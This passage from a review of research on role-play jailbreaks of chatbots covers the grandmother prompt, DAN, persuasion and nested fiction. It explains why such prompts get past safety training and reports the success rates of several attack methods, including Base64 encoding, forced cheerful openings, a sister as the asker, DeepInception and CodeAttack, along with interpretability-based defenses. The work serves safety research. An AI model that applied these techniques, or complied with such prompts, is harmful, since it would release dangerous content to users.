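The wrappers also affected harmless requests. When Llama received harmless versions of the AdvBench requests inside the simulated-attack wrapper's scenario and closing instructions, the judge found harmful content in 31.4% of its replies and useful help in only 14.3%. Either the judge mislabeled harmless replies as harmful, or a wrapper about simulating an attacker draws out dangerous material that the request did not ask for. In the second case, the wrapper's subject accounts for some of the harmful compliance in the main results.

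None of the four wrappers included a relative or an appeal to sympathy, so these percentages may not apply to the grandmother prompt.

### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of jailbreaks. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives usually agree, but a user can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the first two. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives".

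In one attack, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom refuse in the next sentence.

According to Wei and colleagues, DAN works in a similar way. The prompt gives many instructions for playing the character and asks for replies that start with DAN's name. The same reasoning applies to the grandmother prompt. Playing someone's grandmother is a harmless task, and after an affectionate opening in her voice, the most likely continuation is more of the story.

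To test the idea, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. The cheerful opening got GPT-4 to answer 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a plain "Hello!". Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal got it to answer 25%, and the same rules reversed got it to answer none. The samples are small, but the results support the claim that the content of the instructions matters.

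If objectives compete, the instructions about how to answer should be an important part of a role-play prompt. The component experiment is consistent with this. The closing instructions had the largest effect of any single part, and their effect was far larger when the prompt also included a scenario.

The theory explains differences between models less well. Wei and colleagues tested four role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat. The most successful one on GPT-4 worked on 75% of the requests there but never worked on Claude v1.3. Two of the others also never worked on Claude, and the fourth, which adds a rant about OpenAI's policies, worked on 9% of the requests. Claude's objectives also competed, but the safety objective nearly always prevailed.

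Wei and colleagues think Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play. The training seems to have been blunt, because Claude also refused a harmless test question when they placed it inside these role-play prompts. It was also narrow, since at least one of the other methods still worked on Claude for each of the 32 requests.

The position of the text also mattered. The "evil confidant" prompt never worked on GPT-4 as an ordinary user message, but it worked on 53% of the requests when Wei and colleagues put it in the developer's standing instructions. The theory does not explain why the same character worked so much better there.

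Under the "competing objectives" explanation, a role-play prompt succeeds if helpfulness outweighs safety and fails otherwise, but the explanation gives no way to predict how strong each will be. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the models were proprietary.

### Gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues propose a second failure, which they call "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in a form that its safety training never covered.

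Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read it in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests written that way. When they encoded their requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests.

On this account, the grandmother prompt worked because safety training had covered direct requests for napalm but not requests addressed to a dead relative. The account correctly predicts that a developer can block a familiar kind of role-play by training against it, as Anthropic apparently did, and that users will then find a version the training did not cover.

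Unlike Base64 attacks, role-play worked better on the less capable model. The most successful prompt from Jailbreak Chat worked on 97% of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand encoded requests, so the Base64 attack became possible only with GPT-4. Role-play is also written in ordinary language, and fiction is a common form of text. If the grandmother prompt exploited a gap, the gap was in the combination of a familiar form with a forbidden request.

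*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attack techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combined prompt lies further from anything in the safety training, and reports evidence that they can. This would fit the component experiment, in which three ordinary pieces of text had little effect separately but a large effect together. Nobody outside the developer can measure how far a prompt lies from the training examples without seeing them, so users learned that the grandmother prompt fell in a gap in the safety training only when it worked.

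Wei and colleagues also used their two principles to design new jailbreaks. Their best combination worked on 94% of the requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. On another 317 requests, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks, it worked on 93% and 87%. This foresight came from reasoning about how developers train models, without access to weights. However, it concerned encodings and constraints on the answer, and nobody could tell from the principles which new character would succeed.

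Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still said that the specific reasons for these failures were not understood well enough. It keeps both of Wei and colleagues' explanations and tries to make them more precise by relating each to the kinds of language used at different stages of training.

Wei and colleagues expect neither problem to disappear as models grow, because larger models acquire more abilities that safety training would have to cover, and the competition between objectives is part of the training method. In the safety phase for InstructGPT, a model on which GPT-4 builds, OpenAI penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained version and rewarded it for continuing to predict ordinary text well. A developer who trains this way always trades some safety against the behaviour the model learned earlier.

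### Role-play as a skill

Some developers train their models to play characters because customers want tutors, companions and opponents in games. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that role-play jailbreaks use this ability. A model that could not stay in character would have played the grandmother badly and might have given its usual refusal.

Two studies suggest that models don't always take on their character's values, contrary to the simplest version of this idea. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully models play characters across the moral range, and found that they play good characters well and villains noticeably worse. They struggled most to portray deceit, manipulation and selfishness. Models that were better at general conversation were not reliably better at playing villains.

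*RoleCDE* (2026) gave role-playing models dilemmas in which the character's values conflicted with ordinary morality. The models tended to choose the moral option even when the prompt spelled out the role. This tendency varied greatly with the type of role but little with the difficulty of the dilemma.

These results do not suggest that the grandmother prompt should fail, because it does not require a wicked character. The grandmother Clyde played only had to be knowledgeable and talkative, and models play kind, talkative people well. Villain roles may work less well for jailbreaks, which would fit the failure of the evil confidant prompt on GPT-4. This is a guess, since both studies measured acting and moral choices, and a model could play an unconvincing villain and still give accurate instructions.

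### A chatbot that is always playing someone

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, proposes that a chatbot is always playing a role, even when it answers as a helpful assistant. The skill account, by contrast, treats role-play as something a chatbot does on request. The paper compares the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. On this view, as in the later account by Marks and colleagues, many characters are possible at any moment, and each new line changes how likely each one is.

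On this view, a jailbreak makes the conversation look like one in which someone other than the Assistant is speaking, so it does not have to overcome the Assistant's refusal. This suggests why the parts of a wrapper might work so much better together, since each would add evidence about who is speaking.

Suppose that for a plain request, characters who refuse are 20 times as probable as characters who answer. Suppose also that each part of a wrapper makes the answering characters five times as probable relative to the others. The chance of an answer then rises as follows:

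- With no wrapper, the odds are 1 to 20, so the chance is about 5%.
- With one part, they are 5 to 20, or 20%.
- With two parts, they are 25 to 20, or 56%.
- With all three, they are 125 to 20, or 86%.

In this made-up example, the first part has a modest effect, the second has a much larger one, and the third has less room to increase the effect further. The averages from the component experiment roughly follow this pattern. But any process in which a model stops refusing once enough pressure builds up would produce a similar pattern, so the match is weak evidence for the theatrical view in particular.

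The view also has to explain why the Assistant's values persist across so many roles. If the model simply played whoever the text implied, the villains in *Too Good to be Bad* should have been convincing, but they were not. Shanahan and colleagues say the actor metaphor is imperfect because an actor usually commits to one part in advance and a chatbot does not. Post-training may have made well-behaved characters so probable that a few lines of prompt cannot displace them, but this explanation has to be added to the view after seeing the results.

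A role can even make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles such as a mother or a judge. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also used further roles to criticise and revise the answers, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the first role.

A safety method used a mother character, and a jailbreak used a similar one, a grandmother. Both fit the theatrical view of chatbots as playing characters, because a caring relative might plausibly keep a child away from napalm or tell a story about it. Which of these the character does depends on the surrounding scene and instructions, so a developer could not have predicted the grandmother's behavior just from knowing that a chatbot plays characters.

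### Persuasion and the sympathetic relative

The grandmother prompt also resembles an attempt to persuade a person. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion works on models. In 126,000 conversations, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs and chemicals. For each of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, including authority, liking and commitment, they compared a prompt that used the principle with one of similar length and tone that did not.

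Persuasion raised the average compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. All seven persuasion principles had some effect. Liking, in the form of praise, raised compliance from 19% to 26%. Commitment, in which the user first gets an answer to an easier request, raised it from 47% to 83%.

The principle closest to the grandmother prompt is unity, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. In the unity prompts, the model played a chemistry student, and either a stranger or the student's sister asked for the instructions. Averaged over the models and substances, compliance was 23% with the stranger and 45% with the sister. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that, for one steroid, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time with the stranger and 66% with the sister.

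This is the best controlled evidence that including a relative in a role-play prompt can make a model more likely to comply. The persona, the substance and most of the wording stayed the same, and only the relationship changed. But the test differed from the grandmother prompt, in which the relative was the speaker and the user was mourning her. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. The relationship may have much less effect on requests that a model consistently refuses.

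They suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat their own group more leniently. Training on human feedback then rewards replies that seem cooperative. They say they do not know exactly why persuasion works.

If role-play prompts work by persuasion, their emotional content should matter, and the sister experiment supports this. It does not show that an emotional appeal is necessary, since Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers eliminated most refusals without grief or flattery. The persuasion principles are also hard to rank, because their effects varied greatly with how Meincke and colleagues worded them.

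Wang and colleagues offer a more specific psychological explanation, based on the tension people feel when their beliefs and actions are inconsistent. They argue that a harmful request creates a similar conflict between helping the user and following safety rules, and that a role removes this conflict because answering is consistent with being DAN or a detective.

Their theory implies that a model is more likely to agree to larger requests after agreeing to small ones. They built a program that approached each harmful question in steps, for example by developing the setting and characters of a novel. It succeeded on an average of 83.9% of the questions across eight models. On Claude 2, it succeeded on 68.3%, while a program that altered existing jailbreaks never succeeded.

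The commitment result from Meincke and colleagues is consistent with this, as is Willison's remark from the first week of ChatGPT that an early refusal made the chatbot harder to trick. But a model that predicts text should tend to continue a conversation as it has gone so far, whether the earlier replies were refusals or answers, so all of this can be explained without a feeling of tension. Wang and colleagues measured only success rates, which don't distinguish between the two explanations.

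### Moral disengagement

People sometimes do things they know are wrong by telling themselves that the usual standards do not apply, perhaps because they were following orders, the cause was good or it was only a game. Psychologists call this moral disengagement. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026, cited by Chowdhury and colleagues) applies the idea to role-play jailbreaks of language models. In that study, models sometimes acknowledged the safety risks in their written reasoning and then complied anyway.

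*Moral Combat* (2026) uses a related idea in an attack that presents a harmful request as a moral duty and cites historical precedents for it. The theory is that models trained on human writing may have inherited a human weakness for such appeals.

The disengagement account, unlike the skill account, predicts that giving the model time to think should not help much, because the role suspends the model's standards without hiding the harm. The evidence so far is mostly consistent with this. Qwen3 complied with 91.6% of the wrapped AdvBench requests with reasoning switched on and 97.4% with it off, and its compliance on HarmBench barely changed. The models that Meincke and colleagues tested also reasoned before they answered. They sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, yet persuasion still raised compliance on average.

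The component experiment gives less support to the disengagement explanation. The persona had the smallest effect of the three components, both when used alone and when added last. One might expect it to have the largest, since people who disengage often hand responsibility to a role. The scenario could also serve as an excuse, because it presents the task as an exercise or a study, but if that counts, almost any successful wrapper could count as disengagement.

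A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what the model has recognised, because it may omit distinctions that affect the answer or mention ones that do not. To find out whether a model playing a role still distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, researchers have to look at its activations.

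## What happens to harm recognition and refusal inside the model

A role-play wrapper could defeat a model's refusal in two ways. It might disguise the request so well that the model doesn't internally represent it as harmful, or it might leave that representation intact but keep it from triggering a refusal. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by measuring the model's activations, using a method first developed to study ordinary refusals.

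### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer for each token that chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply, which gave one candidate direction per layer and token. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

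When researchers added this difference to models' activations on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse requests they normally answered. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Weakening the same direction in the activations makes models refuse harmful requests less often.

Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, a meaningless string of characters placed after the request. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests projected strongly onto the refusal direction, even when followed by a random string. With the jailbreak string, the projection fell to about the level of harmless requests. The change began in the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally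 drew on the request, but with the jailbreak they drew on the string instead. The result showed that a jailbreak could leave a request readable and still keep it from triggering a refusal. However, it covered only one string and one model, and the string did not resemble a bedtime-story prompt.

Later studies found that a single refusal direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of chatbot safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model could not do. Even so, steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests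 but also more harmless ones.

It was also unclear what the direction represented. Arditi and colleagues called it the refusal direction because of what it did, but noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their data could not settle this because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so any direction that separated harmful from harmless also separated refused from answered.

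### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that end the user's turn.

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Harmful instructions that the model went on to answer were closer to other harmful instructions than to harmless ones. Activations at the end of the input grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so the same instructions were closer to the harmless ones it answered. Zhao and colleagues also tried several neighbouring tokens, but the activations grouped by harm in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

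They then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the input. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless instruction made models refuse it, so ordinary steering could not show that the directions represented different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing would produce opposite words. They told the model that a user wanted to, for example, make a cake, and asked it to reply "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply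 to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This test also answers an objection that Zhao and colleagues raised. The model might have misclassified the instructions it wrongly answered or refused, so the activations at the end of the input could still have grouped by harm. In that case, adding the refusal direction should have made the model classify the cake as dangerous.

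The word "refusal" may overstate what the direction represents. In the LessWrong comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model that replies "No" to a question has answered it. A co-author agreed that the direction might only trigger words that models typically use when refusing, and considered it an open question whether models represent declining to answer as anything more than that.

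Zhao and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts that used meaningless strings, persuasion or ready-made templates. The refusal signal was low across these prompts, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some of them. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal identified 75% of the persuasion prompts that succeeded on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen for unsafe content, identified 17.8%. For the prompts the classifier identified, Qwen2 complied even though information about the harm was available inside the model.

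### DAN compared with other attacks

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, asked whether different jailbreaks affect the two signals differently. They compared DAN with two other attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One, PAIR, uses a second language model to reword the request until it works. The other, CodeAttack, disguises the request as a programming task. These are the signals they measured for successful attacks just before the answer:

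| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN therefore suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, as one might expect of a prompt that states its request openly. CodeAttack suppressed both signals. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the missing harmfulness signal, but the result means a strong refusal signal before the answer does not guarantee a refusal.

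The contrast between the attacks also depends on the layer measured. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were similar around layer 12 but almost at right angles by layer 27, where Chua and colleagues compared the attacks. They found the same patterns across the range of layers where the directions were separate.

Chua and colleagues next measured activations while the model wrote its answer. For DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong and resembled those for harmful answers to plain requests, but for CodeAttack they rose less. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change course. This would fit Wei and colleagues' explanation that a cheerful opening works because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

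The late harmfulness signal shows that harmful answers remain distinguishable from harmless ones during a jailbreak, which would be useful to a monitor, but it doesn't show that the model was close to stopping. Chua and colleagues found the direction for the signal by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, so a harmful answer should score high on it whatever prompt produced it. They also plotted each attack at the token where its signal was strongest.

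### Training the signals to rise together

If DAN works by separating harm from refusal, training a model to activate both together should make it less effective. HARC, short for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling", is a training method based on this idea. It adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a harmful prompt, training reduces this penalty:

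L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the target alignment the developer wants. Suppose m is 0.5 and a DAN prompt has a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1. The harm term is zero because 0.6 exceeds the target, and the refusal term is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Training therefore raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone.

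For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive alignment with either direction. It applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case an attack hides the harm until the model starts answering. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. Because the directions shift as training changes the activations, Chua and colleagues recomputed them every 200 steps.

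They tested the trained models on PAIR, CodeAttack, a set of persuasive rewrites and DeepInception, which places the request inside several layers of fiction. DeepInception is the only one of the four built on storytelling. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
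| DeepInception | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

The training worked least well against CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens a signal that is already present, and CodeAttack prompts produced almost none. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time after training, while CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

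Much of the improvement on fiction did not depend on coupling. When Chua and colleagues trained both models on the same examples in the ordinary way, DeepInception's success rate fell to 9%. But on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, ordinary training raised Llama's refusal rate from 10.9% to 23.9%, while HARC lowered it to 3.5%. HARC barely changed Llama's average score on five tests of general ability. Coupling seems to have helped the model most in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

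Chua and colleagues did not include DAN among the four attacks in their final test, although they found that activations for DAN prompts moved towards those for plain harmful requests after training. They also did not test any closed commercial model, or attackers who know how HARC works and design prompts against it.

### Measuring role-play at two places

DAN changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of its effects come from role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using the four wrappers from their component experiment. They measured activations at the tokens of the request and at the last few tokens before the model starts writing.

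At each place, they averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for the matching harmless ones. The difference for plain requests, r, is the reference, and the difference for wrapped requests is δ. The projection score measures how much of the reference difference survives in the wrapper:

ρ(δ | r) = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in δ and r, and the bottom is the squared length of r. A score of 1 means harmful and harmless requests differ as strongly along the reference direction as they did without the wrapper, and a score of 0 means they no longer differ along it.

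In an invented example with two numbers per activation, let r be (4, 0) at both places, so that its squared length is 16:

- At the request, δ is (3.1, 0.5). The score is (3.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) / 16 = 0.78.
- Where the answer begins, δ is (0.5, 1). The score is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.13.

Most of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests is still present at the request, but little of it remains when the model starts to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", using "relay" to mean the supposed link between this difference and the refusal.

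They took the requests that each model had refused without a wrapper and separated those it now answered from those it still refused. These are the average scores for the AdvBench requests over the last quarter of each model's layers:

| Model | At the request, refusal reversed | Where the answer begins, refusal reversed | Where the answer begins, refusal survived |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
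| Gemma 2 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 has no figure in the last column because the wrappers reversed all of its refusals. For the other three models, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the request. At the start of the answer, it was 0.09–0.14 when the wrapper reversed the refusal and 0.26–0.30 when the model still refused. The HarmBench requests and program-generated role-play prompts gave higher numbers but the same pattern.

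The score measured at the request is a poor predictor of whether a wrapper will work. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, it was even slightly lower for the requests the model still refused. The score measured where the answer begins better separates refused requests from answered ones, but it was far below 1 for both. The wrappers weakened the signal even when they failed, and the models could still refuse with less than a third of the original difference left.

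A low score can mean that the difference between harmful and harmless has shrunk or that it now points in another direction. In the invented example, (0.5, 1) is 28% as long as r and has a cosine similarity to r of 0.45. Multiplying the two gives the score of 0.13. Llama's real figures were close to these, at 29% and 0.47. At the request, they were 99% and 0.81. Chowdhury and colleagues compared successful and failed wrappers in 20 combinations of model, request collection and wrapper. The difference had shrunk more for the successful wrappers in all 20 combinations but had turned further away in only 13, so shrinkage is the more consistent sign of success.

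### How far the measurements can be trusted

The score at the request is high partly because each token's activation can reflect only the text up to that point. The wrapper's closing instructions come after the request, so they cannot affect the activations there, but they can affect the activations where the answer begins. Some gap between the two places would therefore appear even if no link inside the model had failed, and Chowdhury and colleagues say they have not isolated such a failure.

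The standing instruction that complicated their comparison of refusal rates may also have changed these scores. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Gemma shows the same pattern without it.

Some groups were also very small. Llama still refused only 4 of the 457 AdvBench requests in the comparison when they were placed in the academic wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with a common reference for all requests. The gap between reversed and surviving refusals remained in every version.

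The scores are averages over many requests, so they cannot show what happened with any one prompt. The information may also remain even when the difference between averages is small. A probe might still tell harmful requests from harmless ones where the answer begins, even if they differ much less along the original direction.

With these reservations, the results are evidence against the idea that role-play works by disguising the request. They fit moral disengagement and competing objectives, neither of which requires the harm to be hidden. They also fit a gap in safety training, because a model could have learned to recognise harm from its pretraining text without learning to refuse during role-play.

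### Restoring the refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the activations where the answer begins affect the reply by trying to repair them. They subtracted the wrapped difference from the plain difference and added the result to the activations of wrapped harmful requests at a single layer. In the invented example, the repair is (4, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (3.5, −1). They repeated this at different layers and strengths without changing the prompt.

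With the best settings, Llama refused 100% of the requests in all four wrappers. Gemma's best results on AdvBench ranged from 92.3% to 100%, and Qwen2.5's from 71.1% to 100%. Qwen3 was less predictable. The best repair raised its refusals by 100 percentage points in the historian's wrapper but by only 0.2 points in the military one.

These figures show that the activations can control refusal, but they overstate how well a repair would work on new requests, because Chowdhury and colleagues tested each repair on the same requests they had used to build it. They then picked the strongest result across many layers and repair strengths. They describe this test as exploratory.

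In a later experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues took prompts that contained the scenario and closing instructions, and shifted their activations towards those of prompts without the scenario. This reversed the average change that the scenario had caused, rather than restoring the harmful-harmless difference. They used separate requests to build and test the shift. Harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3.

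The same edit also made the models refuse more harmless requests, raising the refusal rate by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. With the military wrapper and one choice of layer, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 100%, although 43% of the replies still offered some useful, safe help. An edit like this may make the model more likely to refuse in general, without restoring its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The first repair test could not reveal this problem because it included only harmful requests.

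### Three attention heads in Llama

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that carry the scenario's effect. They recorded the output of individual attention heads for each request with and without the scenario. They then reran the version with the scenario, replacing the outputs of chosen heads with those from the version without it.

Replacing three heads in layer 15 reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing random groups of other heads from the same layer did not have this effect. For the closing instructions, the most influential part tested was the layer 10 component that processes each token separately. Replacing its output reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points.

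The result for the three heads is fairly robust to mistakes by the language-model judge, since at least 145 of the 516 labels would have to change to eliminate the result. But the final test was not fully independent, because 230 of its 258 requests had appeared in earlier stages of the research. The test also used only the simulated-attack wrapper, without its persona.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. When they replaced the heads' outputs in prompts to analyse an activity with those from prompts to carry it out, harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. However, swapping outputs between two differently worded instructions to analyse also changed the replies. The heads affect the model's replies in this setting, but nobody has established what they do.

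Chowdhury and colleagues studied four open-weight models, four wrappers and two collections of English-language requests, and they examined individual heads in only one model. They do not claim to explain role-play jailbreaks fully or to have identified a unique circuit (a specific set of connected parts that produces the behaviour). They also did not show that the three heads cause the low scores where the answer begins.

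### A different result for nested fiction

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks deceive a model's perception of harm. The researchers trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones in five Llama and Vicuna models, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the probes classified DeepInception prompts as safe at every layer, and PAIR prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones.

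The results may disagree partly because of where activations were measured. The probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether the request is harmful. He and colleagues' analysis of the probes also suggests this. When they translated the probes' directions into the words they make more likely, two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. The probes may therefore have classified DeepInception prompts as safe because the model was about to answer them, regardless of what its activations at the request would have shown. But DeepInception, unlike Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers, also changes how the request appears, so it may hide more of the harm from the model. Measuring activations for DeepInception prompts at both the request and the last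 token would help decide between these explanations.

He and colleagues also identified two attention heads in Llama 2, one that favours refusal and one that favours agreement. They scaled the activity so that the refusal head measured 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head measured 1 on safe ones. DeepInception reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.10 and raised the agreement head's from about zero to 1. With PAIR, the agreement head rose to 0.98 but the refusal head stayed at 1. This matches the active refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found for PAIR and suggests that some jailbreaks outweigh the tendency to refuse without removing it.

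Across the five models, prompts that the probes scored as safer also tended to shift these heads further towards agreement, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. He et al. caution that an accurate probe does not show that the model itself uses the distinction, and neither does a correlation. The interventions by Chowdhury et al. are stronger evidence of cause, but they cover fewer kinds of attack.

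In one example, He and colleagues followed the signals token by token through the answer to a DeepInception prompt. The refusal head showed little activity throughout, and the activations continued to indicate agreement, much as they did for a safe request. With another attack, the model began with an apology, and the refusal head was active for those first words. Its activity then faded, and the model answered the request.

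## How personas are represented inside the model

A role-play prompt changes which character a model speaks as, and measurements of harm and refusal capture that change only indirectly. To study the character directly, Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of three open-weight models playing hundreds of roles and compared them with activations from ordinary Assistant replies. One direction in the activations, which they call the Assistant Axis, tracks how far a model has moved from its default character.

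### Mapping the characters

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, from editors and gamers to ghosts and hive minds. For each role they used five standing instructions, such as one telling the model to be a programmer who loves debugging, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. One was what the model thought of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each instruction with each question gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from each model in its default character.

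Models did not always take on the role, so a language model judge sorted their replies into full role-play, partial role-play (playing the role while still claiming to be an AI), and no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies. Each role could have one average for full role-play and another for partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 averages per model.

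They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Four directions in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama accounted for 70% of the variation among characters. Each average consists of thousands of numbers, so most of the variation lay along a small fraction of the possible directions.

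The first direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but it was nearer the middle on the other leading directions, which were harder to interpret and matched less well between models.

Like the refusal direction, the Assistant Axis comes from a subtraction. Lu and colleagues took the average activation of the default Assistant and subtracted the average of all the fully played characters. The result pointed roughly the same way as the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. They recommend the subtraction to other researchers because the first component can represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, that component did not clearly separate Assistant-like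 roles from the rest.

### The axis before post-training

Post-training produces the Assistant, but something like the axis already exists in the pretrained model. Lu and colleagues fed the post-trained Gemma 2's replies to the pretrained version and repeated the analysis. The first direction was almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. The pretrained model therefore distinguished the characters in much the same way, at least when reading another model's text.

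To find out what the direction represented before post-training introduced the Assistant, Lu and colleagues steered pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama along it and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and acquires other associations later, such as being an AI. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training makes some personas more probable without deleting the others.

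### Steering against persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues first checked that the axis affects which character a model adopts. They gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while identifying themselves as AIs. When they asked Qwen its name in the debugger role, it answered "Qwen". After they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

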